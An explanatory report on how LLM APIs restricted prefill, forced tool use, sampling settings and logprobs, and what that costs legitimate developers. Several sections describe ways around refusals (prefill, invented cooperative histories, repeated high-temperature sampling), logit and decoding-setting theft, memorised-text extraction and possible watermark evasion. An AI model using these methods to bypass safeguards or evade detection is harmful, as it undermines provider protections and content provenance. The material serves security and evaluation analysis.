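Anthropic was still extending prefill in January 2025, when it let developers combine it with tools, but Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, did not support it. Anthropic kept the restriction for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and code that prefills Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5, released in October. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also return an error when a request includes a prefill.

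The system card mentions the history of misuse but doesn't give it as the reason for the removal, which it describes only as "part of a change to our API". The release notes give no reason.

Anthropic still let an auditor model prefill Opus 4.6's replies in its own safety tests, where the auditor looks for bad behaviour in about 2,400 investigations of each model. Anthropic says prefill has modest value for getting the model to describe itself. Because the public can't use prefill on Opus 4.6, Anthropic told the scoring model that harmful behaviour after a prefill wasn't an opportunity for real misuse.

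Anthropic removed partial-turn prefill, but the weaker technique, which it calls full-turn prefill, still works through the public API. For example, a caller could submit a conversation containing three made-up assistant answers in the style of a pirate, then ask a fourth question. The model will probably continue in that style, but it generates the new answer from the first word and can switch to another style.

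An attacker can invent a conversation history in which the model cooperated with misuse. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 is still vulnerable to this, though less so than other models and slightly less than Opus 4.5. Preserved thinking, a later check on edited conversations, wouldn't catch a wholly invented history, because such a history has no thinking blocks to check.

### Forced tool use

A tool is a function that a developer's program makes available to a model, such as a weather lookup. To call a tool, the model writes its name and arguments (the details the tool needs) in a structured format. Normally the model decides whether to call a tool or answer in words. With forced tool use, the caller requires a tool call and can also name the tool. Like prefill, this lets the caller fix what kind of reply the model starts, but the model still writes the arguments. Developers can use forced tool calls,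 like a prefilled opening brace, to get structured data.

Claude Fable 5 rejected prefill but still accepted forced tool use. Anthropic removed forced tool use starting with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, both released later that month, also reject it. Anthropic doesn't mention forced tool use in its release notes for Haiku 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

This time Anthropic did give a reason, which was quality. According to *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, the model always thinks before it answers, and a forced tool call would skip that step. The model would then reason through the problem inside the tool call's arguments, which makes them worse.

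The same explanation would fit Opus 5.5, which also always thinks, although Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives no reason. It fits Sonnet 5.5 less well, because developers can turn off the thinking that model does before answering.

### Prefill outside Anthropic's API

Buying Claude through another company doesn't avoid the restriction. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, which makes software for AI agents, treats prefill as unsupported on Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity posted the resulting error: "The conversation must end with a user message."

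Agno's software avoids the error by adding a user message to the end of the conversation. The request then succeeds, but the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the old one. ProAndMax's workaround turns the prefilled words into an instruction to begin with them, so the reply is no longer guaranteed to open that way.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Google currently allow prefill on their own models. An API that accepts a conversation ending with an assistant message doesn't necessarily continue that message, since the software may close the turn and have the model start a new one. A caller can test this by ending the message mid-sentence and checking whether the reply continues the sentence.

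OpenAI's request format has a setting that forces a tool call. LiteLLM, which translates requests between providers' formats, converts this setting to Anthropic's equivalent, so a request that uses it and worked on Fable 5 fails on Fable 5.1.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can prefill it, because they control the whole token sequence. A company that hosts such a model can leave out prefill, but that won't stop an attacker who can download and run the same weights. Training the model to recover from a bad opening would still help, unless the attacker trains that ability away. Qi and colleagues found that their retrained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though in several cases less so than the original.

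## What do temperature and other sampling controls let a caller learn or change?

A caller who repeats the same prompt often enough can estimate a language model's token probabilities even if the API returns only text. Temperature, top-k and top-p affect how many queries this takes and which tokens' probabilities the caller can measure. These settings also affect what the model writes, so a model that refuses a request at one setting may comply at another.

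### Estimating a probability by counting

When a caller estimates a token's probability p by counting how often it appears in n one-token replies, the standard error (roughly, the estimate's typical distance from the truth) is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Estimating a token probability of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001 takes 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² = 9,900 independent samples. Halving the error takes four times as many. Longer replies hardly help, because they soon diverge and their later tokens follow different text.

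At OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-3, 9,900 queries of five tokens each would have cost between 2 cents and $1. A model that reasons before it answers can cost far more. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so the same number of queries would cost about $99 if the model used 500 reasoning tokens for each.

Rare tokens are the main difficulty in estimating probabilities by counting samples. Measuring a probability p to within a tenth of its value takes about 100/p samples, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million token. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proposes counting for models whose APIs don't return logprobs, and names Claude and Gemini as examples. The method judges whether a particular model wrote a text, so it needs an estimate for every token in the text. If any of those tokens never appears in the samples, the formula gives the whole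 text an estimated probability of zero.

With a reasoning model, counting sampled answers measures something different from a logprob. As *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) points out, the probabilities after a model has reasoned depend on what it wrote in its reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to a 90% chance of *hot* in half of its runs and a 10% chance in the other half. The logprob from a single run would give one of these two numbers, while counting answers across many runs would give 50%. That average is useful for predicting the model's answers but much less useful for working out logits, because it mixes several internal states.

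### What temperature adds

The software divides every logit by the temperature T, so the odds of a less likely token against a more likely one are exp(−gap / T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. With a gap of 10, the odds are about 0.000045 at a temperature of 1 and 0.0067 at a temperature of 2. If these were the only two tokens, the less likely one would appear about once in 22,000 samples at the first setting and once in 149 at the second. A caller who knows the temperature can then calculate the gap:

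gap = T × ln(count of the more likely token / count of the less likely token)

The formula also multiplies any error in the logarithm by T, so the highest temperature isn't the best one. For the same two tokens, measuring the gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes these numbers of queries:

| Temperature | Odds of the less likely token | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000045 | 551,000 |
| 2 | 0.0067 | 15,000 |
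| 4 | 0.082 | 5,700 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 12,700 |

A large vocabulary removes much of this advantage. Suppose the model also has 100,000 tokens that are each 15 below the top logit. Their combined share of the probability is only 3% at a temperature of 1, but 98% at 2. At a temperature of 2, the token 10 below the top logit then appears once in about 8,400 samples instead of once in 149. It appears more often at a temperature of 1.5, about once in 4,400 samples.

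Temperature usually changes the sampled text but not the returned logprobs. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's API and the open program vLLM typically calculate logprobs as if the temperature were 1, whatever the caller has set. A caller who can already see a token's logprob therefore learns nothing more about that token by raising the temperature. But if an API returns the logprob of every token it samples, even one outside the top k, a high temperature is very useful because it makes rare tokens appear, and the caller needs to see each one only once to learn its logprob.

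### How top-k and top-p hide tokens

Top-k sampling sets the probability of all but the k most likely tokens to zero, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. If a provider fixes k at 2, the toy model never produces *weak* or *gone* after "The tea is", however many samples the caller draws. Top-p also excludes tokens outside its group, but the size of that group varies with the prompt. Neither setting changes the relative odds of the remaining tokens, so the caller can still measure them.

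A caller who can choose k can use top-k to exclude the 100,000 unwanted tokens. If the token with the gap of 10 is the second most likely, it again appears once in 149 samples with k set to 2 and a temperature of 2. The caller can also list the tokens ranked by probability by raising k by one at a time and seeing which new token appears.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) shows that a caller who can choose both top-k and temperature can give the token ranked r a probability of at most 1/r. The caller approaches this limit by setting k to r and raising the temperature until all r tokens are almost equally likely. (The proof lowers the temperature towards 0 instead, which must be a slip, because that would leave only the top token.) In the toy model, with k set to 3, *weak* has a probability of 0.090 at a temperature of 1 and 0.186 at 2, and approaches one third as the temperature rises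 further.

Because of this limit, measuring a whole vocabulary by counting takes too many samples to be practical. Even if all 100,000 tokens were equally likely, a caller would need about 1.2 million samples on average to see each one at least once.

### Seeds, watermarks and unstable servers

Counting works only if the samples are independent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how software draws a token using a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. In one common method, the generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the software compares it with the running total of the probabilities. In the toy model, a number below 0.644 gives *hot*, one between 0.644 and 0.881 gives *cold*, and so on. The same seed and probabilities always give the same token, so 9,900 queries with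 one seed count as a single sample. A caller who can set the seed can use a different one for each query.

A fixed seed might even help an attacker who can also change the temperature. Suppose the seed produces the random number 0.7. The toy model then answers *cold* at a temperature of 1 and *hot* at 0.5, where *hot* has a probability of 0.865. The caller can repeatedly halve the range between these temperatures to find that the answer switches at a temperature of about 0.845, where the probability of *hot* must be 0.7. This is as fast as the binary search with logit bias. But the caller would need to know the random number, perhaps by running the same software themselves, and the provider's servers would have to reproduce it exactly.

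Real servers, however, can calculate slightly different probabilities for identical queries, as Finlayson and colleagues found with gpt-3.5-turbo. These differences could move the switching point in a search, or change the answer at temperature 0 when two tokens are nearly tied. They matter less for counting, which averages over them.

Watermarks could be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark replaces ordinary random numbers with ones that depend on a secret key and the preceding few words. Someone with the key can later check whether a text follows the pattern. Taken literally, this means the same preceding words always lead to the same choice, so repeating a prompt would add little information. But Anthropic doesn't discuss repeated prompts, and its software may add other randomness. A caller could reword the prompt slightly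 to get a new draw, though that would also change the probabilities.

*How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry Anthropic's watermark if the caller sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic doesn't explain why, and it gives this warning only for Sonnet 4.6. Several other watermarked models, such as Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, reject non-default values. Someone who wants unmarked text from Sonnet 4.6 could therefore try changing the temperature, but they couldn't be sure it had worked without access to Anthropic's detector.

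### Has anyone recovered logits this way?

No one seems to have published a demonstration that a caller can recover a production model's logits with temperature and top-k alone. Carlini and colleagues, who raised the possibility, used logit bias in all their own attacks, and so did Chen and Gong in 2026.

Counting samples can in principle measure the gaps between a few likely tokens, as the formula for the gap shows, but stealing the last layer this way looks impractical. Halving the error takes one more query in a binary search but four times as many samples when counting. Measuring the gap between two equally likely tokens with a standard error of 0.00001 would take 40 billion samples, and the attack needs thousands of gaps for each of thousands of prompts. It also depends on telling very small singular values from zero, which sampling noise would probably make impossible. The search with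 a fixed seed would avoid this problem, but only on a server that behaves almost perfectly.

### Stealing a product's sampling settings

The same arithmetic can reveal the temperature if the caller knows the logits. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used it to recover the settings of a text generator built on another company's model. Choosing those settings can be expensive. In the paper's example, a company spends $63,000 on having people judge 100 paragraphs from each of nine configurations, with 20 judges per paragraph.

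The attacker sends the same prompt several times. If the replies differ, the product samples at random. If they are all the same, the product uses either greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, or beam search, which keeps several partial replies and picks the one that is most likely as a whole. To tell these apart, the attacker repeats the prompt and asks for a reply one token longer each time. The earlier words may change under beam search but never under greedy decoding. In one example, "Students opened their doors to the public" became "Students opened their doors for the first time" when the reply grew by a token.

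For a product that samples, the attacker compares the model's true probabilities for two tokens, pᵢ and pⱼ, with the frequencies in the product's replies, fᵢ and fⱼ:

T = ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) / ln(fᵢ / fⱼ)

Suppose a product built on the toy model produces *hot* 865 times and *cold* 117 times in 1,000 replies. The true probabilities are 0.644 and 0.237, so the formula gives a temperature of 1 / 2, or 0.5. The formula works even if the product also uses top-k or top-p, because those settings don't change the odds between the remaining tokens.

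To find k, the attacker counts how many different tokens appear after a prompt. If several prompts give the same number, that number is probably k. The attacker needs enough samples to see even the least likely of the k tokens. A token with probability p fails to appear in n samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still 0.7% when p = 0.0001 and n = 50,000. Prompts with many plausible next words therefore work best.

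To estimate the top-p setting, the attacker divides a token's true probability by its frequency in the output. In the toy model with a top-p of 0.9, *hot* has a true probability of 0.644 but appears 66.5% of the time. The ratio is 0.968, which is the total probability of the three tokens that top-p kept. This is well above 0.9 because the toy vocabulary is so small. A model with many possible next tokens gives a closer estimate.

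Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo with settings they had chosen, not on any company's product. On GPT-3, they estimated a temperature of 0.7 as 0.701 and a top-p of 0.8 as 0.801. Their estimates were less exact when the settings combined top-k and top-p. On GPT-2, they estimated a top-k of 40 as 35 and a top-p of 0.8 as 0.833. They also identified the type of decoding correctly for all 100 randomly configured systems. The most complicated case took about 400,000 queries, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40 at 2023 prices, depending on which of the four versions of GPT-3 was used.

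The attack mainly requires the true probabilities of the top two tokens. In 2023 an attacker could get them from OpenAI's logprobs, or from an open model if the product used one. They are harder to get when the product uses a current closed model that returns no logprobs. An attacker doesn't need them to find k by counting tokens or to tell greedy decoding from beam search.

As a defence, Naseh and colleagues suggest replacing a token with another likely one 10% of the time. This made a temperature of 0.8 look like 0.925 and hardly changed the perplexity of the product's stories. But it seems likely to do more harm than good in most products, because replacing a tenth of the tokens could easily break a computer program or change a number.

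### Repeated tries and safety tests

A reply with probability p appears at least once in n independent tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A harmful reply that a model gives once in 1,000 tries will probably not show up in a test with one reply per prompt. An attacker who sends the prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it. Even if a test of 1,000 replies finds no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who also makes 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of getting a harmful reply.

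The sampling settings change p itself. Suppose a model can start its reply with either a refusal or an agreement, and the refusal's logit is higher by 7:

| Temperature | Chance of agreement per try | Chance in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.00008% | 0.008% |
| 1 | 0.09% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 95% |

A developer who tested this model only at temperature 0 would never see it agree. Qi and colleagues used prefill to show that a chat model that has started a harmful answer often continues it, so a single first token can strongly affect whether the model complies. But a high temperature also makes the rest of the reply less coherent. If the API accepts prefill, an attacker can avoid this by sampling only the first few tokens at a high temperature, then prefilling them and continuing at a low one.

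Researchers reported in 2023 that some open chat models refused harmful requests at their default settings but answered many of them when only the sampling settings changed. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. There is still reason to test any model at more than one setting if the caller can change its settings.

Repeated tries can also recover text that a model has memorised. *Beyond Indistinguishability* gives an upper limit on the chance of reproducing a passage in n tries, based on the rank r of each of its tokens:

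1 − (1 − 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … )ⁿ

Greedy decoding never produces a ten-token passage in which eight tokens are the model's first choice and two are its second. With the best sampling settings, a single try has at most a 25% chance of producing it, and ten tries have at most a 94% chance. The attacker would have to change the settings for each token to reach these limits, because with one setting for the whole reply, the randomness that helps produce the two second-choice tokens also causes mistakes in the other eight.

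### Models that no longer accept sampling settings

Anthropic stopped accepting non-default values for temperature, top-p and top-k with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also return an error for non-default values, and Haiku 5.5 can do so. In August Anthropic removed the three settings from the message functions in its Python library. Its release notes give no reason for the removal and don't mention the restriction for Opus 5, Opus 5.5 or the Fable models.

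OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar restriction, and it is unclear whether Google's newest Gemini models accept custom values.

Some resellers hide the change from their customers. OpenRouter, for example, ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. Existing programs keep working, but a safety tester who asks for temperature 0 gets replies at the default temperature and may not notice.

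Fixing the sampling settings stops a caller from making rare tokens more common and removes the temperature-0 answers that the binary search with logit bias relies on. It also makes safety tests more representative, because the tester and the attacker have to use the same settings. But it doesn't limit the number of tries, so a caller can still count replies at the default setting or repeat a harmful request until the model complies.

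## What do the restrictions cost legitimate users?

A developer who used prefill only to get valid JSON has lost little, because the newer structured outputs feature does that better. Developers who need to measure a model's uncertainty have lost more, and so have outsiders who want to check which model a provider is running. Researchers have measured some of these losses. Much of the other evidence comes from complaints on developer forums, which show that something broke but not how often.

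### Setting a threshold

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customer complaints into "urgent" and "routine". Having an employee check a complaint costs $5, and missing an urgent one costs $50. If the model's probability of "urgent" is p, a check is worthwhile when 50p is more than 5, or p is above 0.1. The company can apply this threshold if it receives logprobs, but if it receives only the label, it gets "routine" for everything below 0.5. For 100 complaints with a probability of 0.3, following the label would miss about 30 urgent ones and cost $1,500, whereas checking all 100 would cost $500.

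Without logprobs, the company could ask the model about each complaint ten times and have staff check the complaint if any of the answers is "urgent". This would catch 97% of the complaints that have a 0.3 probability of getting that answer, but it would also send staff 18% of those with a probability of only 0.02. More samples would separate the two groups better but cost more.

Ten samples cost about ten times the output tokens of one. The prompt needn't cost ten times as much, because providers give discounts for rereading a stored prompt. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price for this on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Output is the larger expense if the model reasons before it answers. The company could also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which adds only a few tokens. Here is the cost for a model that uses 500 output tokens per answer, at $20 per million:

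| Method | Output tokens | Cost per complaint |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with its logprob | 500 | $0.0100 |
| One answer with a stated percentage | about 505 | $0.0101 |
| Ten answers | 5,000 | $0.1000 |

### Are the substitutes accurate?

All three methods are useful only if the numbers match what happens. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. The tester sorts N answers into groups with similar confidence and calculates

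ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |share correct in group g − average confidence in group g|

where n_g is the number of answers in the group. If a model is 90% confident in 60 answers and gets 45 right (75%), and is 60% confident in 40 answers and gets 24 right (60%), the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 on factual questions. The confidence percentages the models stated often had about half the calibration error of their answer probabilities, which had to be estimated from ten samples because the APIs didn't return them. Asking for a percentage also takes fewer queries than sampling. But those models are several generations old, and the result doesn't show how either method compares with real logprobs on a current model.

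A company with a few hundred labelled complaints can also correct a badly calibrated score. If the model is right 75% of the time when it outputs a confidence of 90%, the company can treat 90% as 75%. This fails if the model outputs 95% for nearly every complaint, because no correction can separate complaints with the same score. Logprobs vary continuously, so they rarely give many complaints the same score.

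Logprobs are less useful, however, when a model reasons before answering, because they reflect only one run's reasoning, and another run might have ended with "routine" instead of "urgent". The lack of logprobs in GPT-6 Astra is therefore a smaller loss to developers than it would be in an older model that answers immediately.

### Finding the doubtful part of an answer

In a longer reply, logprobs can show which word is uncertain. If a model writes "The bridge opened in 1932" and every token has a probability above 0.9 except the year, at 0.35, a program can highlight the year for a person to check, and the model doesn't have to generate any extra text. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, a 2025 paper, builds a detector for invented facts from the short lists of logprobs that some APIs return, so the detector can't work on an API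 that returns none.

A word can have a low probability because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, even when the fact itself is not in doubt. The model might have been equally likely to write "The bridge was completed in 1932", which would lower the probability of "opened" without making the year less certain. Repeated sampling avoids this confusion if the program compares the meaning of the replies instead of their wording. If seven of ten replies give 1932 and three give 1934, the year is doubtful. Neither method catches a mistake that the model makes every time with high probability.

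### Scoring a benchmark

Researchers often test a language model on multiple-choice questions by putting each possible answer after the question and adding up the logprobs of its tokens. The model writes nothing, and the researchers count it as correct if the right answer has the highest total. Longer answers usually have lower totals because they have more tokens, so some researchers divide each total by the answer's length.

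The totals also reveal progress that the answers hide. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and two versions of a model give these results:

| Version | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | −0.95 (39%) | −0.70 (50%) | Sydney |
| Later | −0.75 (47%) | −0.72 (49%) | Sydney |

The logprobs would show a researcher that the later version had nearly got the answer right, but a researcher who saw only the chosen answers would conclude that nothing had changed. Reliably detecting the same change in the probability of "Canberra" by counting sampled answers would take roughly 500 samples of each version.

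This kind of scoring needs the logprobs of text the researcher supplies, which OpenAI stopped returning in 2023 when it ended the combination of echo and logprobs. If an API still returns the top 20 logprobs, the researcher can label the answers A to D and read the probabilities of the four letters in one query. Prefilling "The answer is (" almost guarantees that a letter comes next, so this workaround is less dependable without prefill. Lettered answers also make the test slightly different, because the model has to match its answer to the right letter. The original method still works on open models, because researchers can compute the logits themselves.

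If an API returns only text, the researcher has to let the model write an answer and then extract it. This method is closer to how people use a chat model, so it may be the better test of a finished product. It works poorly for a model with no chat training, which may continue the question instead of answering it.

### What logit bias did

OpenAI kept logit bias in 2024 and changed only its effect on logprobs, so customers could still use it to block or encourage words. Finlayson and colleagues warn that removing it altogether could seriously reduce an API's usefulness, but they support this with examples, such as blocking unwanted tokens, and don't measure the loss.

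Constrained generation replaces some of those uses. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the format, and the provider's software blocks every token that would break it. If the schema requires a "label" field whose value is "urgent" or "routine", then after the value's opening quotation mark the software allows only tokens that can begin one of those words. This works much like a logit bias of −100 on every other token, except that the software updates the list of blocked tokens at each position. Because the caller's own logit bias stays the same throughout the reply, constrained generation suits JSON much better.

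But a schema can't make a word slightly more likely. The recipe site that used a bias of 5 to get more mentions of "microwave" would have to ask for them in the prompt and check how often the word appeared.

OpenAI's change hurt customers who combined logit bias with logprobs. The developer in *Logit_bias does not work now* had given chosen tokens a bias of 100 so that the list of top logprobs would contain only those tokens. In the toy model from earlier, a developer who cared only about *weak* and *gone* could add 100 to both, which brought them to the top with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. After the change, a list of the top two shows *hot* and *cold*, whatever the bias.

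The developer has two ways around this. If both tokens are among the 20 that the API now returns, the developer can divide each probability by their sum. That gives 0.087 / (0.087 + 0.032) = 0.731, the same number as before. Wording the prompt as a choice between the two answers makes both more likely to be on the list. If they aren't, the developer can still add a bias of 100 to both tokens and sample at a temperature of 1. The bias still affects which token the model produces, so *weak* will appear in about 73% of replies. A hundred samples will usually estimate this to within about nine percentage points.

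Another forum user wanted to know, in *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, whether a logit bias had changed a reply. The model titled a story "Whispers of the Engine Guru", and after the user blocked "Engine" it wrote "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard". The person who replied said the obvious test, looking for the bias's effect on the logprobs, no longer works.

At temperature 0, however, the change may make it easier to tell whether the bias affected the model's choice. Because the returned logprobs now ignore the bias, "Engine" should still top the list where the model wrote "Wrench". If the model produces a token that is clearly not the most likely one, that is good evidence that the bias changed the choice. At higher temperatures, it could just be chance. The same reply also claims that non-default sampling settings usually switch logit bias off, but offers no test to support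 this.

### What replaced prefill

Anthropic once promoted prefill warmly. An earlier guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, said that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" Claude's performance in some cases. It recommended the technique for skipping introductions, enforcing formats such as JSON, and keeping Claude in character during role-play. The current guide, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, says that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses unnecessary, and suggests a replacement for each:

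| What prefill did | Anthropic's replacement | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the format | Structured outputs, or a tool with a fixed list of labels | Little, if a schema can describe the format |
| Skipped the introduction | An instruction to answer directly, with a program to remove any introduction that slips through | A guaranteed opening |
| Avoided needless refusals | A clearer request | A way past the refusal when the clearer request fails |
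| Continued an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes where the reply ended | A seamless join |
| Repeated reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages or through tools | A reminder in the model's own voice |

Structured outputs produce valid JSON more reliably than prefill. A prefilled brace guarantees only the first character, and the model can still leave out a comma later. With structured outputs, Anthropic promises that the whole reply will follow the schema. It released the feature in beta in November 2025 and took it out of beta on 29 January 2026, one week before releasing its first model without prefill. The feature was then still in beta on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, so developers there had a less settled replacement for prefill.

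Prefill is harder to replace when it is used to continue an interrupted reply. With prefill, the model could resume even in the middle of a word. Now it starts a new reply, in which it may repeat a few words, add a remark about continuing, or change the style. Anthropic also suggests retrying the request, which costs more. If Claude Opus 5.5 stops after 3,000 tokens, sending those tokens back as input costs about 1.2 cents, while having the model write them again costs 6 cents. The user also has to wait for that part of the reply twice.

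To keep a model in character, Anthropic's *Increase output consistency* recommends describing the role in the system prompt and listing likely situations with the response each one calls for. Developers can also still include complete earlier replies written in the character's voice. Anthropic has published no comparison of these methods with prefill, for role-play or anything else in the table, so its claim that most developers no longer need prefill is plausible but untested in public.

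The row about refusals shows the conflict most clearly. Honest developers prefilled replies to get past needless refusals, using the same technique attackers use to get past justified ones. Because the API receives the same kind of request from both, Anthropic couldn't remove prefill for attackers and keep it for honest developers.

### What broke when Claude 4.6 rejected prefill

Many of the programs that failed may have been using prefill by accident. An agent, a program that lets a model take many steps on its own, sends the conversation back to the model after every step. If the last message comes from the assistant, older Claude models treat it as a prefill and continue it, and the developer may never notice. Claude 4.6 returns an error instead. Agno reported that the change caused silent failures and malformed requests in its software for building agents.

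Users of Google's programming tool Antigravity described the most costly failures. In a thread titled *Bug*, one user reported giving Claude a long project brief, which it worked on for several minutes before the session stopped with an error. The user had spent 130 of the tool's credits and received nothing usable. Another reported losing 500 credits, and a third said the problem had lasted at least three months. The first user suspected that Antigravity was adding an unfinished assistant message to the end of the conversation.

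A user in *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model* (2026) could chat with Claude in May but got the same error whenever Antigravity tried to create a file. Creating files worked after the user switched to Gemini. Somebody else in the thread fixed the problem by updating Antigravity. This suggests that the errors disrupted customers' work until the toolmaker adapted its tool, but had little lasting effect after that. The threads don't show how many users the errors affected.

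Working around the error can make the problem harder to notice. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn avoided the error on Databricks, a data platform that resells access to Claude, with a small program that deletes the final assistant message before forwarding a request. That works if the message was there by accident. If a program relied on the message to shape the output, the request succeeds but the format is wrong, and no error explains why. A Databricks employee advised logging every deletion to find out which programs this affects.

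The employee also suggested sending requests that need prefill directly to Anthropic. This wouldn't help with Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the thread, because Anthropic rejects prefill on every model from Claude 4.6 onwards. Both people in the thread blamed Databricks for a limit that applies everywhere. The restriction also takes up developers' time when confusion like this leads them to look for a provider that accepts prefill for these models, since none does.

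### Variety and repeatable experiments

A developer who wanted ten different names for a product used to raise the temperature and sample ten times. On models with fixed sampling settings, developers usually ask for ten different names in one reply instead. This can work better, because the model can see which names it has already written and avoid repeating them. It also uses the prompt only once. It works less well when the answers should be independent, as in simulated survey responses.

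Researchers set the temperature to 0 for the opposite purpose, to make experiments repeatable. But according to a developer's blog post, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Anthropic says that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. If a small difference between servers changes one token, the rest of the reply may change too.

Temperature 0 did remove most of the randomness, though, so a researcher without it has to average over more runs. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and the model gets 100 of them right only half the time when it samples. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) = 5, or one percentage point of the score. A real improvement of one point would be hard to see in a single run. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation but costs four times as much. The average is also a better measure of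 what ordinary users will get, since their replies are sampled too.

Fixed settings create another problem if the provider changes the defaults. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models, to reduce errors in tool calls. A researcher who needed the old behaviour could set the value back to 0.999. They couldn't reverse such a change on a model that rejects non-default values, and they might not know about it if the provider didn't announce it.

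As with prefill, some tools were slow to adapt. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor's developers acknowledge that their code editor was still sending a temperature setting to a model that no longer accepts one.

The biggest obstacle to repeating an experiment is model retirement, not sampling. Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the provider can run the experiment. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and all ordinary requests to them now fail.

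### Has the model changed?

A hospital that has tested a model on its own cases needs to know if the provider replaces it. A reseller's customer may want to check that they are getting the listed model, not a smaller or compressed version. Logprobs make both checks easy, because almost any change to the weights moves them slightly. Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked GPT-4.1's logprobs for the single letter "x", request one token of output and compare the average logprobs over time. They report that this method is more sensitive than earlier ones and 1,000 times cheaper, one of the few measured estimates of what customers lose without logprobs.

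Finlayson and colleagues propose a more informative test based on the subspace that contains all of a model's logits. In the toy model, a customer who knows the tea and soup columns can work out from the logits of *hot* and *cold* after "The coffee is" that *weak* must have a logit of 3. If the API gives 2.6 instead, the last layer has changed. If all four values have changed, for example to 1.2, −1.1, 3.4 and −2.3, but still fit some mixture of those columns, the last layer is the same and something before it has changed.

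The possible results and their likely explanations are:

| Logits | Subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in only a few directions | A small add-on to the weights, known as a LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Further training of the whole model |

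The researchers tested how precise this signature is on Pythia-70M, an open model whose makers published many versions saved during training. An output from one version fitted that version's subspace but not the subspaces of the versions just before and after it. The researchers haven't yet shown how to detect a LoRA update efficiently.

The same test could show that a company is selling an open model under its own name in breach of the model's licence, even if a hidden prompt disguises the model. A match would be strong evidence, because two separately trained models are very unlikely to share a subspace. But the company could have trained the model slightly to avoid detection, so a mismatch would prove little.

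OpenAI's restriction made this audit more expensive on older models, but still possible. Once someone has mapped a model's subspace and published the result, checking one new prompt without logprobs would cost roughly 8 cents at the price Finlayson and colleagues assume. On GPT-6 Astra, the audit and the attack are equally impractical.

### Detecting a change from text alone

A customer who sees only text has to compare many replies to detect a change in the model. Suppose an update lowers the toy model's probability of *hot* from 0.644 to 0.600. The logprob falls from −0.440 to −0.511, which a few queries would reveal unless the server is very unstable. Without logprobs, the customer would have to count how often *hot* appears, and would need about 1,900 samples from each version to detect the change four times out of five with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

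Longer replies and several prompts make the comparison more efficient. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect replies to the same prompts from an API and from a copy of the model they run themselves, then test whether replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected the changes they tried, such as compressed weights, about three times out of four.

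"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models using only the text of their replies, and found that 11 differed statistically from the weights Meta had published. The method needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which customers don't have for closed models like Claude or GPT. They can only compare new replies with old ones from the same API, so they might notice an update but couldn't tell whether they had the right model in the first place.

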